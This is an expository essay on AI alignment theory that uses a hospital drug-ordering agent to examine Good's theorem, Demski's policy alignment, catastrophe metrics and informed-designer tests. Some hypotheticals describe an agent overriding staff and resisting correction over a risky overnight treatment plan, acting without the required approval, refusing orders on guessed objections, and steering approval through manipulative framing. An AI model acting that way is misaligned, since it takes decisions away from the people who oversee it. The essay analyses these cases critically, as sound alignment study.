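London and Mohseni (2025) list the formal conditions of Good's theorem in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. The action must not change how likely each state of the world is, the information must be free, the agent must carry out its plan, and its prior must meet certain technical requirements. Without such restrictions the theorem fails, and Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. An argument about an agent that acts for someone else needs further conditions, of which five matter most in practice.

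*The agent and its designers share a goal.* The theorem guarantees a result that is better by the chooser's own values. Suppose the agent wanted the worst result for the hospital. Without the report, it would buy B and the hospital would get 4. With the report, it would buy A only after an alarm, which is the worst policy in the table, and the hospital would get 0.75. Better information makes an agent with the wrong goal more harmful. The theorem also assumes that the chooser's values are settled. London and Mohseni prove a separate result about the benefit of refining one's own values, but that result doesn't show that an agent may refine its designers' values for them.

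*The evidence is sound.* Suppose the safety reports are worthless and raise an alarm for 80% of drugs, safe or unsafe. An agent that trusts them will buy B 80% of the time, and the hospital will average 4.2, less than the 5 it would get from an agent that never read them. The agent also needs to know what it has observed. Ahmed and Salow describe a person who glances at an unmarked clock, can't tell exactly what she has learned, and buys a losing bet as a result.

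*The agent reasons correctly from the evidence.* Suppose the agent moves on to a class of drugs in which only 1 in 200 is unsafe. After an alarm, a drug in this class has only about a 7% chance of being unsafe, because most alarms are false. If the two options have the same values as before, the agent should buy the new drug, since 7% is below the 12% threshold. An agent with the right goal and the right report will still wrongly buy the older drug if it confuses this 7% chance with the 80% of unsafe drugs that trigger an alarm.

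*Nobody reacts to the policy.* If the maker of B learns that the agent switches to B after any alarming report about A, it can pay for such reports. Their error rates will then differ from the ones the hospital used to choose the policy. London and Mohseni credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses can make gathering information harmful. In such cases, the designers may have reason to hold the agent to a policy they chose in advance.

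*The agent has the authority to act.* The theorem ranks actions by their expected value and doesn't cover who may take them. If the hospital requires a pharmacist to approve every change of drug, the agent's evidence gives it good reason to recommend B, but it still isn't allowed to order B without approval. People might want such a rule even for an agent that is usually right, because they want a say in important decisions or can't yet tell how often it is right. Under this rule, an agent that has read the alarm should send the report to the pharmacist and hold the order for A.

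## When are the designers' own beliefs the right standard?

The theorem about free evidence compares a chooser who has more information with the same chooser who has less. It doesn't cover an agent and designers who start from different priors. They can read the same report, reason correctly from it and still want different drugs.

Suppose again that the agent starts out thinking half of all new drugs are unsafe, its designers think one in ten is, and they agree on everything else. After an alarm, both would buy B. Without an alarm, the designers would buy A, but the agent still puts the chance that A is unsafe at about 0.17 and values A at only 1.3, so it buys B every time. By the designers' beliefs, always buying B is worth 4, compared with 8.25 for buying A unless there is an alarm. The agent values the designers' policy at only 2.45, so it expects to do better by always buying B.

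Under the action-time standard, a reviewer judges the agent by the evidence it had when it acted. But here the agent and its designers have the same evidence, and the reviewer still has to choose a prior.

### Two formulas

Demski's 2018 post *Policy Alignment* argues for the designers' prior. It imagines an agent that helps a perfectly rational human. For each action *a* that the agent could take in its state of knowledge *e*, the agent calculates

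Σ Pₕ(*s* | the agent takes *a* when in *e*) × Uₕ(*s*)

and takes the action with the highest total. The sum runs over *s*, the complete descriptions of how the world might be. Pₕ stands for the human's probabilities, and Uₕ for the human's utility function, which gives each *s* a number for how much the human values it.

The usual alternative is value learning, in which the agent works out what the human values and then pursues it using its own beliefs. The agent then maximizes

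Σ Pₐ(*s* | the agent takes *a* when in *e*) × Uₕ(*s*)

where Pₐ stands for the agent's probabilities. With the priors above, the first formula has the hospital's agent buy A when there is no alarm, and the second has it buy B.

The condition "takes *a* when in *e*" describes one branch of a policy. The designers' January beliefs already favour buying B on the branch with an alarm, so an agent that uses their prior still buys B there, even if no designer ever reads the report.

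Demski modelled policy alignment on updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai originated. An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best according to its original prior, so its later choices never conflict with its earlier plans. Under policy alignment, the agent uses the human's prior instead of its own, to prevent conflicts between the agent and the human.

### Trading belief against value

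The second formula works only if someone can separate what the human values from what the human believes. People's choices may not be enough to do this.

Compare our hospital with a second one that has different beliefs and values:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A is unsafe | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of A if safe | 10 | 14.8 |
| Value of A if unsafe | −40 | −4.8 |
| Value of B | 4 | 4 |
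| Expected value of A | 5 | 5 |

The second hospital expects far more unsafe drugs but minds them much less. Both hospitals would buy A in January, and they would agree with each other after any safety report, because their expected gains and losses from buying A are equal. The expected gain from A being safe is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for the first hospital and 0.5 × 10.8 = 5.4 for the second. The expected loss from A being unsafe is 0.1 × 44 = 4.4 for the first and 0.5 × 8.8 = 4.4 for the second. An observer who saw every purchase they made, or would make, between these two drugs could not tell the hospitals apart.

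Suppose the job now goes to an agent that thinks A has a 0.3 chance of being unsafe. Using the first hospital's values, it calculates that A is worth −5 and buys B. Using the second hospital's values, it calculates that A is worth 8.92 and buys A. If the agent has inferred the values from past purchases, it can't tell from them which values to use, so "the hospital's goal, with the agent's beliefs" has no definite meaning. Using the hospital's beliefs as well removes the ambiguity, since either column then leads to the same purchase.

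The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker found a more general way to trade probability against value, which Demski calls Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. Let P(X) be the probability of a statement X, which may describe an action, and let V(X) be the expected value of the world if X is true. Pick four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and replace P and V with

P′(X) = P(X) × (*c*V(X) + *d*)

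V′(X) = (*a*V(X) + *b*) / (*c*V(X) + *d*)

If *ad* is greater than *bc*, *c*V(X) + *d* is positive for every X, and the new probabilities still add up to 1, then P′ and V′ obey all the usual rules and rank every pair of statements in the same order as P and V. But the new probabilities depend on the old values, so someone who knows only the ranking can't tell which part of it comes from belief.

Demski gives the example of an agent that cares only about love and seems to ignore evidence that love isn't real. The agent may think love is almost certainly real, or it may not care what happens if love isn't real, and its choices fit both explanations.

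Stuart Armstrong, whose conversation with Demski prompted the post, had shown that a similar problem arises when people are irrational. Any values can fit a person's behaviour, given the right assumptions about their mistakes. Demski understood Armstrong to be hopeful even so, because we already know a lot about what people want.

One critic, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, thought there must be some real difference between beliefs and values. He suggested that probabilities change with new information, whereas an ideally rational person's values don't. Shah also wrote the earlier comment about the lottery ticket, and a sentence from that comment reappears almost word for word in his summary of the post in *Alignment Newsletter #13* (Shah, 2018).

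That difference is real, but watching the hospitals react to news would not reveal it. An alarm multiplies the odds that A is unsafe by 16 at either hospital. The probability rises from 0.1 to 0.64 at the first and from 0.5 to 0.94 at the second, and both then switch to B. Asking the hospitals would help more. Demski doubts that even stated preferences can separate the two, which is right if people only say which option they prefer. But designers can also write "we think one new drug in ten is unsafe", and anyone who takes them at their word then knows their probabilities. The problem is therefore most serious for an agent that has to infer its goal from what people do.

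### A digit of pi and a box of money

The two formulas can lead to different choices even if the agent knows the human's values exactly. Demski shows this with cases in which someone else responds to the agent's policy, a situation that Good's theorem excludes.

The first case is counterfactual mugging, a standard puzzle in decision theory. Omega, an imaginary and highly reliable predictor, picks a digit far into pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $10. If the digit is odd, Omega pays the agent, say, $1,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 had the digit been even.

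The human knows no more than the first hundred digits and gives each result a probability of one half. Under those beliefs, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 10 = $495 and refusing is worth nothing, so the human would rather have an agent that pays. The agent has the first million digits in memory and knows that this one is even. If it uses the second formula, it refuses, because paying loses $10 by its own beliefs.

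Shah thought that an agent that knew the digit should refuse to pay. He also found it strange that a person who knows the digit should refuse, while a person who doesn't know it, but is sure that the agent does, should want the agent to pay. Demski accepted that the example won't persuade anyone who rejects paying in general, and offered a second one.

In this problem, Omega puts either $10 or $1,000 in a box, and the agent can press a button to take all of the money or half of it. Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the agent will take half, and otherwise puts in $10. The agent's database contains a proof of what Omega does from the start, so the agent knows how much money is in the box. Taking all of a known sum is better than taking half, so an agent that uses the second formula takes everything, as Omega predicted, and gets $10. An agent that would take half gets $500.

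A human who doesn't know what is in the box, but knows how Omega fills it, would want the second kind of agent. Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect. If they are right with probability *p*, an agent that takes half can expect 5 + 495*p* dollars and one that takes all can expect 1,000 − 990*p*, so taking half is better whenever *p* is above about 0.67.

The box example makes a stronger case than the digit of pi example. One could defend an agent that refuses to pay Omega by pointing out that it kept $10 it would otherwise have lost, and that the $1,000 was never on offer. This defence doesn't work for the agent that empties the box, because that agent actually ends up with less money.

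It is less clear that the agent's use of its own beliefs is to blame. One commenter argued that because Omega's action depends on the agent's, a proof of what Omega does also settles what the agent will do and leaves it nothing to decide. The commenter added that a value-learning agent with a good decision theory could get the $500 if the proof weren't built into its prior. Demski replied that the agent might not notice the connection, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. He agreed that removing the proof would help, provided the agent still knew enough to understand the situation.

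That proviso matters because an agent can also start with too little knowledge. Demski considers a very broad prior with no information specific to our world. An updateless agent with such a prior might give more weight to some strange universe than to ours. If powerful beings there offered to promote human values in their universe if the agent promoted alien values on Earth, the agent might accept. An agent using the human's prior would refuse this bargain unless humans would approve of it. The human's prior also leaves out the digits of pi and the proof about the box. Demski's main point is that the agent should return to the human's prior when it evaluates its policies.

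Agreements between people can have the same structure without a perfect predictor. Say two hospitals agree in January that whichever has drugs to spare will help the other in a shortage. In March the agent learns that its own hospital has plenty and the other has run out. Given what the agent knows in March, sending the drugs may be a pure loss for its hospital. But if the other hospital had expected the agent to reason like this, it would not have made the agreement, and the agent's hospital would have had no protection. The designers therefore have good reason to want an agent that keeps to the January policy. The two formulas will often give the same result here too, because breaking the agreement would damage the hospital's reputation and perhaps lead to a lawsuit.

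### A plan with no time to discuss it

In Demski's remaining case, which involves no predictor, an agent and the humans it serves have very different priors about some plan and no time to test who is right.

Suppose the agent could move every patient in the hospital to a new treatment tonight. Success would be worth 100, failure −200, and doing nothing 0. The agent gives the plan a 0.95 chance of success, for an expected value of 85, while the staff give it a 0.1 chance, for an expected value of −170. A value-learning agent would go ahead, but a policy-aligned agent would not, which Demski considers the right result.

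Demski grants that a value-learning agent might have tried to prevent a standoff with humans, since it would take into account that people want to be involved in big decisions about their future. But if it was highly confident in its plan and thought the humans were opposing it irrationally, it could still resist them. A policy-aligned agent can be equally confident and still stop, because it may think people would want it to accept correction on principle, though Demski doesn't claim it would always think so.

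Whether stopping is right depends on whether the staff's figure of 0.1 already takes the agent's record into account. If agents of this kind had been right in four out of five such disagreements, staff who knew this should have revised that figure. Roughly, if the agent's figure is accurate with probability *q* and the staff's with probability 1 − *q*, the plan is worth 85*q* − 170(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above two-thirds. Staff who trusted the agent that much would want it to proceed, so both formulas would give the same answer. The formulas differ only when the staff have considered the agent's record and still don't trust it, or when it has no record. In those cases, the agent's confidence is a poor reason to override the staff, because a badly calibrated agent would be just as confident.

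The policy-aligned agent can also get this wrong, because it has to estimate the staff's probabilities using its own beliefs. Demski thinks this is a smaller risk. The agent will stop if it knows the staff would strongly object, however good the plan looks to it, but it will go ahead if it wrongly believes they would approve.

### Can an agent with human beliefs outperform humans?

The most common worry about the proposal was that human beliefs are often poor. One commenter, jbash, said emphatically that he did not want an agent to do what he thought he would prefer. He wanted one smarter than he was that could achieve things he could not foresee, in ways he could not think of. Shah asked how an agent could outperform people at a task if it wasn't allowed to have better estimates of what would happen. He thought the proposal was close to imitation learning, in which a system copies what people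 do.

Demski answered that the agent can still search through far more plans than a person could. It can also use methods the person trusts, such as machine-learning algorithms. In another of his examples, someone turns management problems at work into precise planning problems and trusts a piece of software to solve them, so the agent runs the software and reports the answers. The agent would not use the software if the person thought it would find plans that met the stated conditions but caused trouble elsewhere. Demski admits that people can be mistaken about which software to trust.

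Another commenter doubted that even this would work. Suppose a manager's software picks one staff rota out of a million. Before it ran, the manager would have given each rota a one-in-a-million chance of being the best. Judged by those beliefs, printing rota number 417,302 looks almost worthless, although printing whichever rota is best looks excellent. Demski said he would try to write up a proof that the agent could do what he had claimed.

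The first formula suggests a partial answer, because it evaluates an action together with what the agent knows when it takes it. The manager would approve the policy "Print rota 417,302 when the trusted software has selected it." This works only if the manager can understand the description of the agent's state, and Demski notes that parts of a large data stream may mean nothing to any human. He suggests that the agent choose among short, abstract descriptions of its policy, but concedes that people might still be unable to understand a policy written as a computer program.

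Perhaps the agent could explain its plan before getting approval. Shah worried that an agent that changes people's beliefs to win their approval is aligned with something it can manipulate. The formula gives some protection because it uses the beliefs people hold before they hear the explanation. They will approve of a policy of explaining first if they expect honest explanations, but not if they expect to be manipulated.

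Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", was so unsure what his own prior should be that he didn't want an agent to learn it and use it uncritically. If probabilities measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want the agent to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they measure how much a person cares about each possible world, then perhaps the agent should use that person's probabilities.

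Demski replied that someone this uncertain expects to change their mind after hearing good philosophical arguments. An agent working from that person's prior would allow for this and might put considerable effort into looking for such arguments. But he was not fully convinced by updateless decision theory, and did not know whether any set of beliefs should be locked in forever. He also thought real human beliefs are probably incoherent, so an agent would have to decide which parts of them to discard as irrational. Value learning has the same problem with human values.

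One commenter proposed a compromise for anyone who had to build an agent immediately. The agent would use the human's values and its own beliefs, but ask for clarification whenever its choice departed too far from what the human would approve. That seems sensible for the hospital's drug orders, which can usually wait for an answer. It doesn't settle the case of the new treatment, where by assumption there is no time to ask.

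### Would a perfectly informed agent be aligned?

Demski and Shah's exchange ended in a disagreement about what alignment means. Suppose an agent had the true human utility function and a prior that exactly matched our universe. Shah said he would be happy with such an agent even if it could not justify its beliefs to anyone. Demski said people would have no reason to trust it. They might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. Demski would call it aligned only if it could explain, in a way people understood, why its beliefs had to be right.

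They disagreed less about what to build. Shah thought his own kind of alignment wasn't achievable in practice and that Demski's was a reasonable objective for practical reasons. Shah's agent would serve people better than any other if they left it running. But people deciding whether to switch an agent on can't check its beliefs against the true state of the universe. They have to rely on their own beliefs, including those about how reliable the agent is.

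### Rating an agent by beliefs it doesn't hold

Evaluating an agent before switching it on is different from telling it which beliefs to act on. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the designer's beliefs for the evaluation and leaves open which beliefs the agent acts on.

Marklund and colleagues model the world as a set of states, with a reward function that represents the designer's preferences. A prior assigns probabilities to three unknowns: how the world responds to actions, what state it is in when the agent becomes available, and what the true reward function is. Other researchers commonly treat such a prior as the agent's initial beliefs. Marklund and colleagues object that the designer often chooses those beliefs and builds them into the agent. The beliefs are then part of what is being evaluated, so it makes little sense to use them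 as the standard.

The hospital example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Here are four agents that share the hospital's values, read the same safety reports and differ only in their priors:

| Agent's prior chance that A is unsafe | What it buys | Value by its own beliefs | Value by the designers' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always A | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | A unless there is an alarm | 8.25 | 8.25 |
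| 0.2 | A unless there is an alarm | 6.8 | 8.25 |
| 0.5 | Always B | 4 | 4 |

Rating agents by their own priors would reward overconfidence. The first agent is certain that A is safe, so it ignores every alarm and expects a perfect result each time. It would therefore get the highest rating.

The table also shows that an agent can do well by the designers' beliefs without sharing them. The third agent believes unsafe drugs are twice as common as the designers think, but it makes the same purchases as the second and gets the same rating. An agent can also get a good rating without always buying whatever looked best in January. The first agent always buys it and gets a lower rating than the two that respond to alarms. The model of Marklund and colleagues also allows a policy to depend on everything that has happened so far, so the designer's prior can be used to rate an agent that learns things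 the designer never will.

Their formula for performance is

V = E[ *r*\*(S₁) + γ*r*\*(S₂) + γ²*r*\*(S₃) + … ]

where *r*\* is the true reward function, S₁, S₂ and so on are the states that follow once the agent starts acting, and γ is a number of at least 0 and below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. E stands for the average over everything the designer is uncertain about.

This uncertainty has two sources. *Empirical uncertainty* is ignorance of the facts, such as how often new drugs harm patients. *Specification uncertainty* remains even when the designer knows the facts, because writing them down precisely takes time and effort. A pharmacist may recognize a bad outcome at once but need months to write a program that identifies every bad outcome. Until then, the pharmacist is in effect unsure which program is right. Marklund and colleagues assume that all uncertainty about the reward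 function is specification uncertainty, since people could state their preferences in full if they had enough time. That is a strong assumption, because Wei Dai's doubts about his own prior suggest that some people would still be unsure of their priors after a lot of thought, and they may also still be unsure of their values.

The average also accounts for uncertainty about which agent the design process will produce. Suppose the hospital's process has a 0.95 chance of producing an agent that responds correctly to alarms and a 0.05 chance of producing one that only minimizes cost and always buys B. The process's rating is then 0.95 × 8.25 + 0.05 × 4, or about 8.04. This rating applies to the process before the designers have worked out the details, so a process with a good rating can still produce a bad agent. The hospital can use the rating to help decide whether to go ahead with the project,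 but not to tell whether a particular agent or purchase went wrong.

Marklund and colleagues use the measure to define catastrophe by comparing an agent's performance with two reference values. The *baseline value* is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys an agent. The *orthogonal value* is what the designer can expect from a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, roughly as if all the benefits of past human effort had disappeared. The closer performance falls to the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is. In one example, the world is a 48-by-48 grid with one especially good square and one especially bad one, and past human activity has brought the world's state near the good square. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 would be about halfway between them.

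They arrived at the orthogonal value after dropping an earlier reference value, which they had used in a draft of their March 2026 paper on consequentialist objectives and catastrophe. The earlier value was what a maximally competent agent would achieve if it pursued a goal unrelated to human preferences. That definition depended on what such an agent would be likely to do, which isn't obvious.

A rating based on the designers' beliefs is only as accurate as those beliefs. Suppose half of all new drugs are unsafe. The agent that always buys B would then earn the hospital 4 per order on average, the ones that respond to alarms would earn 2.45, and the one that always buys A would lose 15. The designers would have ranked the agent that always buys B last, even though it earns the most. Marklund and colleagues allow the evaluator to use a third party's beliefs instead, and a drug regulator with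 records on thousands of new drugs could estimate the share that are unsafe better than either the hospital or its agent.

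## What would the designers have wanted had they known?

A good rating before launch doesn't tell the hospital whether a particular purchase in March was right. For that, it could use a definition from the LessWrong commenter who raised the issue of later information in 2024. He suggested that an aligned agent does what we would want if we were in its place and knew what it knew. He called this a decision rule and avoided the term "utility function" because he thought that not even one person has a well-defined one.

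A reviewer can apply this informed-designer test in three steps:

1. Take the designers' values as they stood when the designers set the goal.
2. Add the evidence that the agent had when it acted.
3. Work out what people with those values and that evidence would have chosen, and compare it with what the agent did.

For the drug order, step 1 supplies the values of 10, −40 and 4, step 2 supplies the alarm, and step 3 gives B.

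Step 2 should include the agent's evidence but not its prior. So the earlier agent that always bought B, because it assumed that half of all new drugs are unsafe, fails the test whenever there is no alarm. But if that figure came from records of past drugs, the records are evidence, and designers who had seen them might also want B.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, describes a similar substitution in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. A person is about to drink from a glass, not knowing that it contains bleach. An AI system with an accurate model of the person will predict that they drink it. If the system can split that model into what the person wants and what they believe, it can replace those beliefs with its own, run the model again and find that the person wants water. Yudkowsky's version replaces all the person's beliefs, including their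 prior. Both versions face the earlier problem of separating values from beliefs.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers have long debated a similar test for what is good for a person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds it up in stages. On the simplest view, something is good for you if you want it. That fails for someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so the next version counts only what you would want if you had information about it. Later versions also require information about the alternatives, the ability to understand it all, experience of what each option is like, and sound reasoning.

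By then the informed person may have little in common with the original. If an uneducated labourer had learned mathematics and enjoyed proving theorems, he might want to spend his time on hard problems. We learn little from that about what would be good for him as he is.

Peter Railton proposed a repair in 1986, defining a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they looked at their actual situation with full information and no errors of reasoning. The informed self acts as an adviser to the actual self. In one of Shemmer's examples, an informed self with a trained palate wants expensive wine but doesn't want it for the actual self, who wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price.

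The phrase "in its place" needs the same correction. Suppose a host asks an agent to choose wine for a dinner, and the agent has read ten thousand wine reviews. A host who had read them might have become a connoisseur. A reviewer judging the agent's choice should ask what that connoisseur would choose for the host who will actually drink the wine.

Shemmer objects that Railton doesn't say how the adviser is supposed to adjust. Being well informed doesn't make the adviser kind, and if we add that the adviser wants what is good for the person, the definition becomes circular. This is a serious problem for a definition of well-being, but a less serious one for testing agents, since the designers have usually said something about what they want.

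Why should a wish that nobody has had count for more than the one the designers expressed? The philosopher David Enoch raised a version of this question. He argued that checking a watch's batteries makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If people's desires are what makes things good for them, there seems to be no reason to improve those desires before relying on them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, even though they would love it. Sobel's answer works well for instructions because people nearly always give them with some picture of the result in mind.

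### The financial market

The 2024 post argues that because no human could take in everything a trading agent would know, there are no examples of what a person in the agent's position would want. It concludes that an agent built on this definition would be practically incapable of operating.

The commenter said that unclear wishes are the person's problem, not the agent's. He also suggested imagining the same person trading in the market and comparing the quality of their decisions with the agent's. He warned that a fair comparison might be tricky because people play down their own bad decisions.

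People can often apply their values to a short summary of the evidence, without absorbing all of it first as the objection assumes they must. Suppose an investor asks an agent to increase her savings. It reads a million prices and news items and finds a trade with a 60% chance of gaining $300 and a 40% chance of losing $200. The expected gain is $180 − $80 = $100. If she cares only about the money, she can tell from these figures whether she would want the trade, without reading any of the million items.

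But she may care about something the summary leaves out. If the trade would finance a mine that poisons a river, she won't learn that from the two dollar figures. To write a good summary, the agent has to know which facts matter to her, so it needs a fair grasp of her values before anyone can run the test.

One could instead imagine an enhanced investor who can read everything, but there are many ways to enhance her. Oleg Trott's *Alignment* (2024) proposed giving an AI system the goal of doing what a chosen person would have wanted after careful thought. A commenter replied with a long list of objections to ideas of this kind, including the researcher Richard Ngo's earlier point that there is no canonical way to scale up a human. For example, an investor with a better memory might want different trades from one with more patience.

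Another commenter guessed that the result would be fairly stable for modest improvements, such as someone twice as smart who thinks for ten times as long with ten times the information, but might never settle as the improvements grew without limit. If that is right, a reviewer should imagine the designers with only as much extra intelligence, thinking time and information as the decision requires.

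### When learning changes what people want

Step 1 holds the designers' values fixed, but information can change values as well as beliefs. *On the limits of idealized values* gives several examples. Alfred cares about his dog, which is really a simple, unconscious robot. If he knew this, he would stop caring about it in the same way. Cindy tries to raise people's average utility, but would try to raise the total instead if she learned more about the odd implications of her view.

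Alfred's case is easier because he presumably wanted a companion with feelings all along and was wrong about whether he had one. Correcting that mistake needn't change his deeper values. Cindy, however, would learn something about her own principle that would lead her to replace it. An agent that raises the total instead of the average is following values she would reach by thinking further, not the ones she has now.

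Shemmer describes an even harder case, in which the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. The converted self wants the actual self to convert too, but from the actual self's point of view that would be unreasonable. Shemmer answers that the informed self may give only advice that somebody could in principle justify to the actual self, or at least to someone the actual self has good reason to trust.

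The hospital could face this problem too if the agent learns that the maker of B tests its products on monkeys. If the hospital already objects to such tests, the news is clearly relevant to the order. If it has never taken a position, some managers would turn against B on hearing the same news and others would not. In that case, an agent that refuses to buy B because the managers *might* have objected is choosing the hospital's values for it.

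Some changes in what a person wants shouldn't count. Yudkowsky points out that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want an AI system to treat this as a reason to give him any. He suggests judging possible futures by the values he has now, which include views about which new desires he would like to acquire and satisfy. Trott's wording of the goal similarly refers to what a person "would have wanted" before the system became superhuman, so the system can't make the goal easier to achieve by changing the person's mind.

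The drawback of fixing the date is that people also change their values for good reasons. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, discusses people in the later stages of dementia, who may lose their grip on things that used to matter to them. Should those who decide for them follow their former values or their present perspective? An agent with a ten-year-old goal raises much the same question, except that its designers can usually still say what they want.

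### When the goal refers to something that isn't there

More information can also show that the thing the designers cared about doesn't exist. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines caring about the happiness of ghosts. A person with this value wants ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are wouldn't be enough. What should an AI system do for this person if there are no ghosts?

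Wentworth argues that most human values have this structure. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. These variables are part of a person's model of the world and may not match anything in the world itself.

This creates a dilemma for an AI system that is trying to help. If it uses the person's model, it inherits their mistakes and predicts badly, but its own, better model may not contain the things the person cares about. Wentworth is more hopeful about finding a match for trees than for ghosts. Even an alien could recognize trees as a pattern, because examining one tells you something about the others. But he knows of no general method for finding what, if anything, a person's concept corresponds to in another model.

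Medical categories sometimes fail in a milder way. Suppose the hospital asks for the best drug for a certain disease, and the agent reads new research showing that it is really two diseases. Of the hospital's 100 patients, 70 have the first disease, and drug A would give each of them one extra year of life. The other 30 have the second, and drug B would give each three extra years. Neither drug helps the other group.

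If the agent can buy both drugs and the doctors can tell the diseases apart, informed designers would want both. If it can buy only one, A helps more patients, but B adds more years, 90 against 70. The hospital didn't have to decide whether "best" meant helping more patients or adding more years while it believed that all its patients had the same disease and would respond alike. Unless the hospital's other decisions show how it makes such trade-offs, step 1 gives the agent no value to apply.

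### The same facts, presented differently

Wentworth also describes an AI system that tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. In one world, there is a genocide in an obscure country. Few of the pictures show any sign of it, so the person ranks that world about as high as one without a genocide. When the system does show news footage of mass graves, the person ranks that world low. The system may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

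The person needed more information, but nobody can look at a whole world, so someone has to choose the pictures, and that choice affects the ranking.

Even people who have all the relevant facts may answer differently depending on how someone describes them. Yudkowsky cites the finding that people feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as gains of the same size. Suppose the hospital's managers count losses double, and go back to January's choice, before any report:

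- *They treat B as the normal purchase.* Compared with B, A offers a gain of 6 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 44 with probability 0.1. Counting the loss double, this comes to 5.4 − 8.8 = −3.4, so they choose B.
- *They compare both drugs with the worst result, −40.* Nothing now counts as a loss. A offers an expected improvement of 0.9 × 50 = 45 and B offers 44, so they choose A.

The probabilities and results are the same in both cases, so an agent that chose the description could get whichever answer it preferred without lying.

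Yudkowsky would have the system convert such judgements into values for final outcomes, whatever the starting point. The hospital did this when it wrote down 10, −40 and 4, and A comes out ahead on those numbers however the choice is described. Where no such numbers exist, Sobel's discussion of ice cream suggests that designers could vary the order and wording in which they consider a decision. A careful test of someone's favourite flavour would similarly vary the order of the samples and clean the palate between them. If the designers keep choosing the same option, the reviewer can be fairly confident of what they would have wanted. If their choice keeps changing, no single action counts as what they would have wanted.

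### Is there a single informed point of view?

Two philosophers doubted that better procedures could save the idea of a fully informed person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questioned the ideal of a "bird's-eye" view of all the lives one might lead.

Some lives can be fully appreciated only by a certain kind of person. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing between such lives with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which leaves one's tastes as they were. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

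Perhaps the adviser could try the lives in turn. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, distinguishes two ways of doing so. If the adviser remembers the earlier lives, it won't experience the later ones as someone new to them would. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its verdicts at different times may conflict, and someone has to find a way to combine them. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel adds that the limitations such accounts remove help shape our capacity to value things as we do.

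Norlin replies that Rosati shows the adviser to be puzzling, not impossible, and that her arguments apply only if the adviser must know everything about the options. They may not apply to an adviser who knows only as much as the actual person is capable of knowing. A commenter on Gwern's summary argued that an account of someone's well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head. Another pointed out that some comparisons are easy, such as comparing a day Alice spends reading a good book with a day Bob spends being beaten up by angry baboons.

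These replies are enough for most of what people ask of agents. The informed-designer test adds to the designers' knowledge what an agent knew about one decision, and reading a drug's safety report doesn't make a hospital manager a different person. Sobel's and Rosati's objection matters more if a teenager asks an agent to plan her education. The agent may have excellent forecasts of her life as a surgeon and as a violinist. If each future self would be glad of her own path, the forecasts don't settle which path the teenager would want.

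If an agent has several designers, they might have wanted different things even if all of them had been fully informed. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) considers whether idealized advisers could still rank the same options differently, and how to combine their rankings if they do. Suppose three fully informed managers rank three drugs. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever drug the agent buys, two managers would have preferred the same alternative.

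### What contracts leave out

Employers and customers have the same problem when they write contracts, because they can't list everything that might happen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to such a contract. An ideal contract, called a complete contingent contract, would specify what the person doing the work receives for every action in every possible state of the world, but in practice nobody can write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" leaves out what both sides would want if a hurricane destroyed the crop.

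Economists give several reasons for such gaps. One is that the drafters never thought of a circumstance. Another is that they knew they would learn more later and deliberately left a term open, planning to renegotiate or let a court decide.

The designers could foresee the safety report, but not its result. Their January probabilities already implied what they would want after an alarm, so a reviewer can apply the informed-designer test with arithmetic alone. Now suppose the agent discovers that its order for A would use up the region's supply and leave a nearby children's hospital with none. Nobody had thought of this in January, and updating a prior can't add a possibility that the prior left out. The reviewer therefore can't calculate the designers' answer from their earlier beliefs, and has to construct it from whatever else they are known to value.

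When a human worker's contract leaves something out, courts and social norms fill in much of what is missing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase appears in its path. The robot gets a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract. Someone who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

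Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could write all these norms into an AI system, since that would be as hard as writing a complete contract. They propose building systems that can consult the norms as people do. They offer this as a research agenda and conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites their paper and draws on contractualism, a family of views that judge conduct by what people could agree to.

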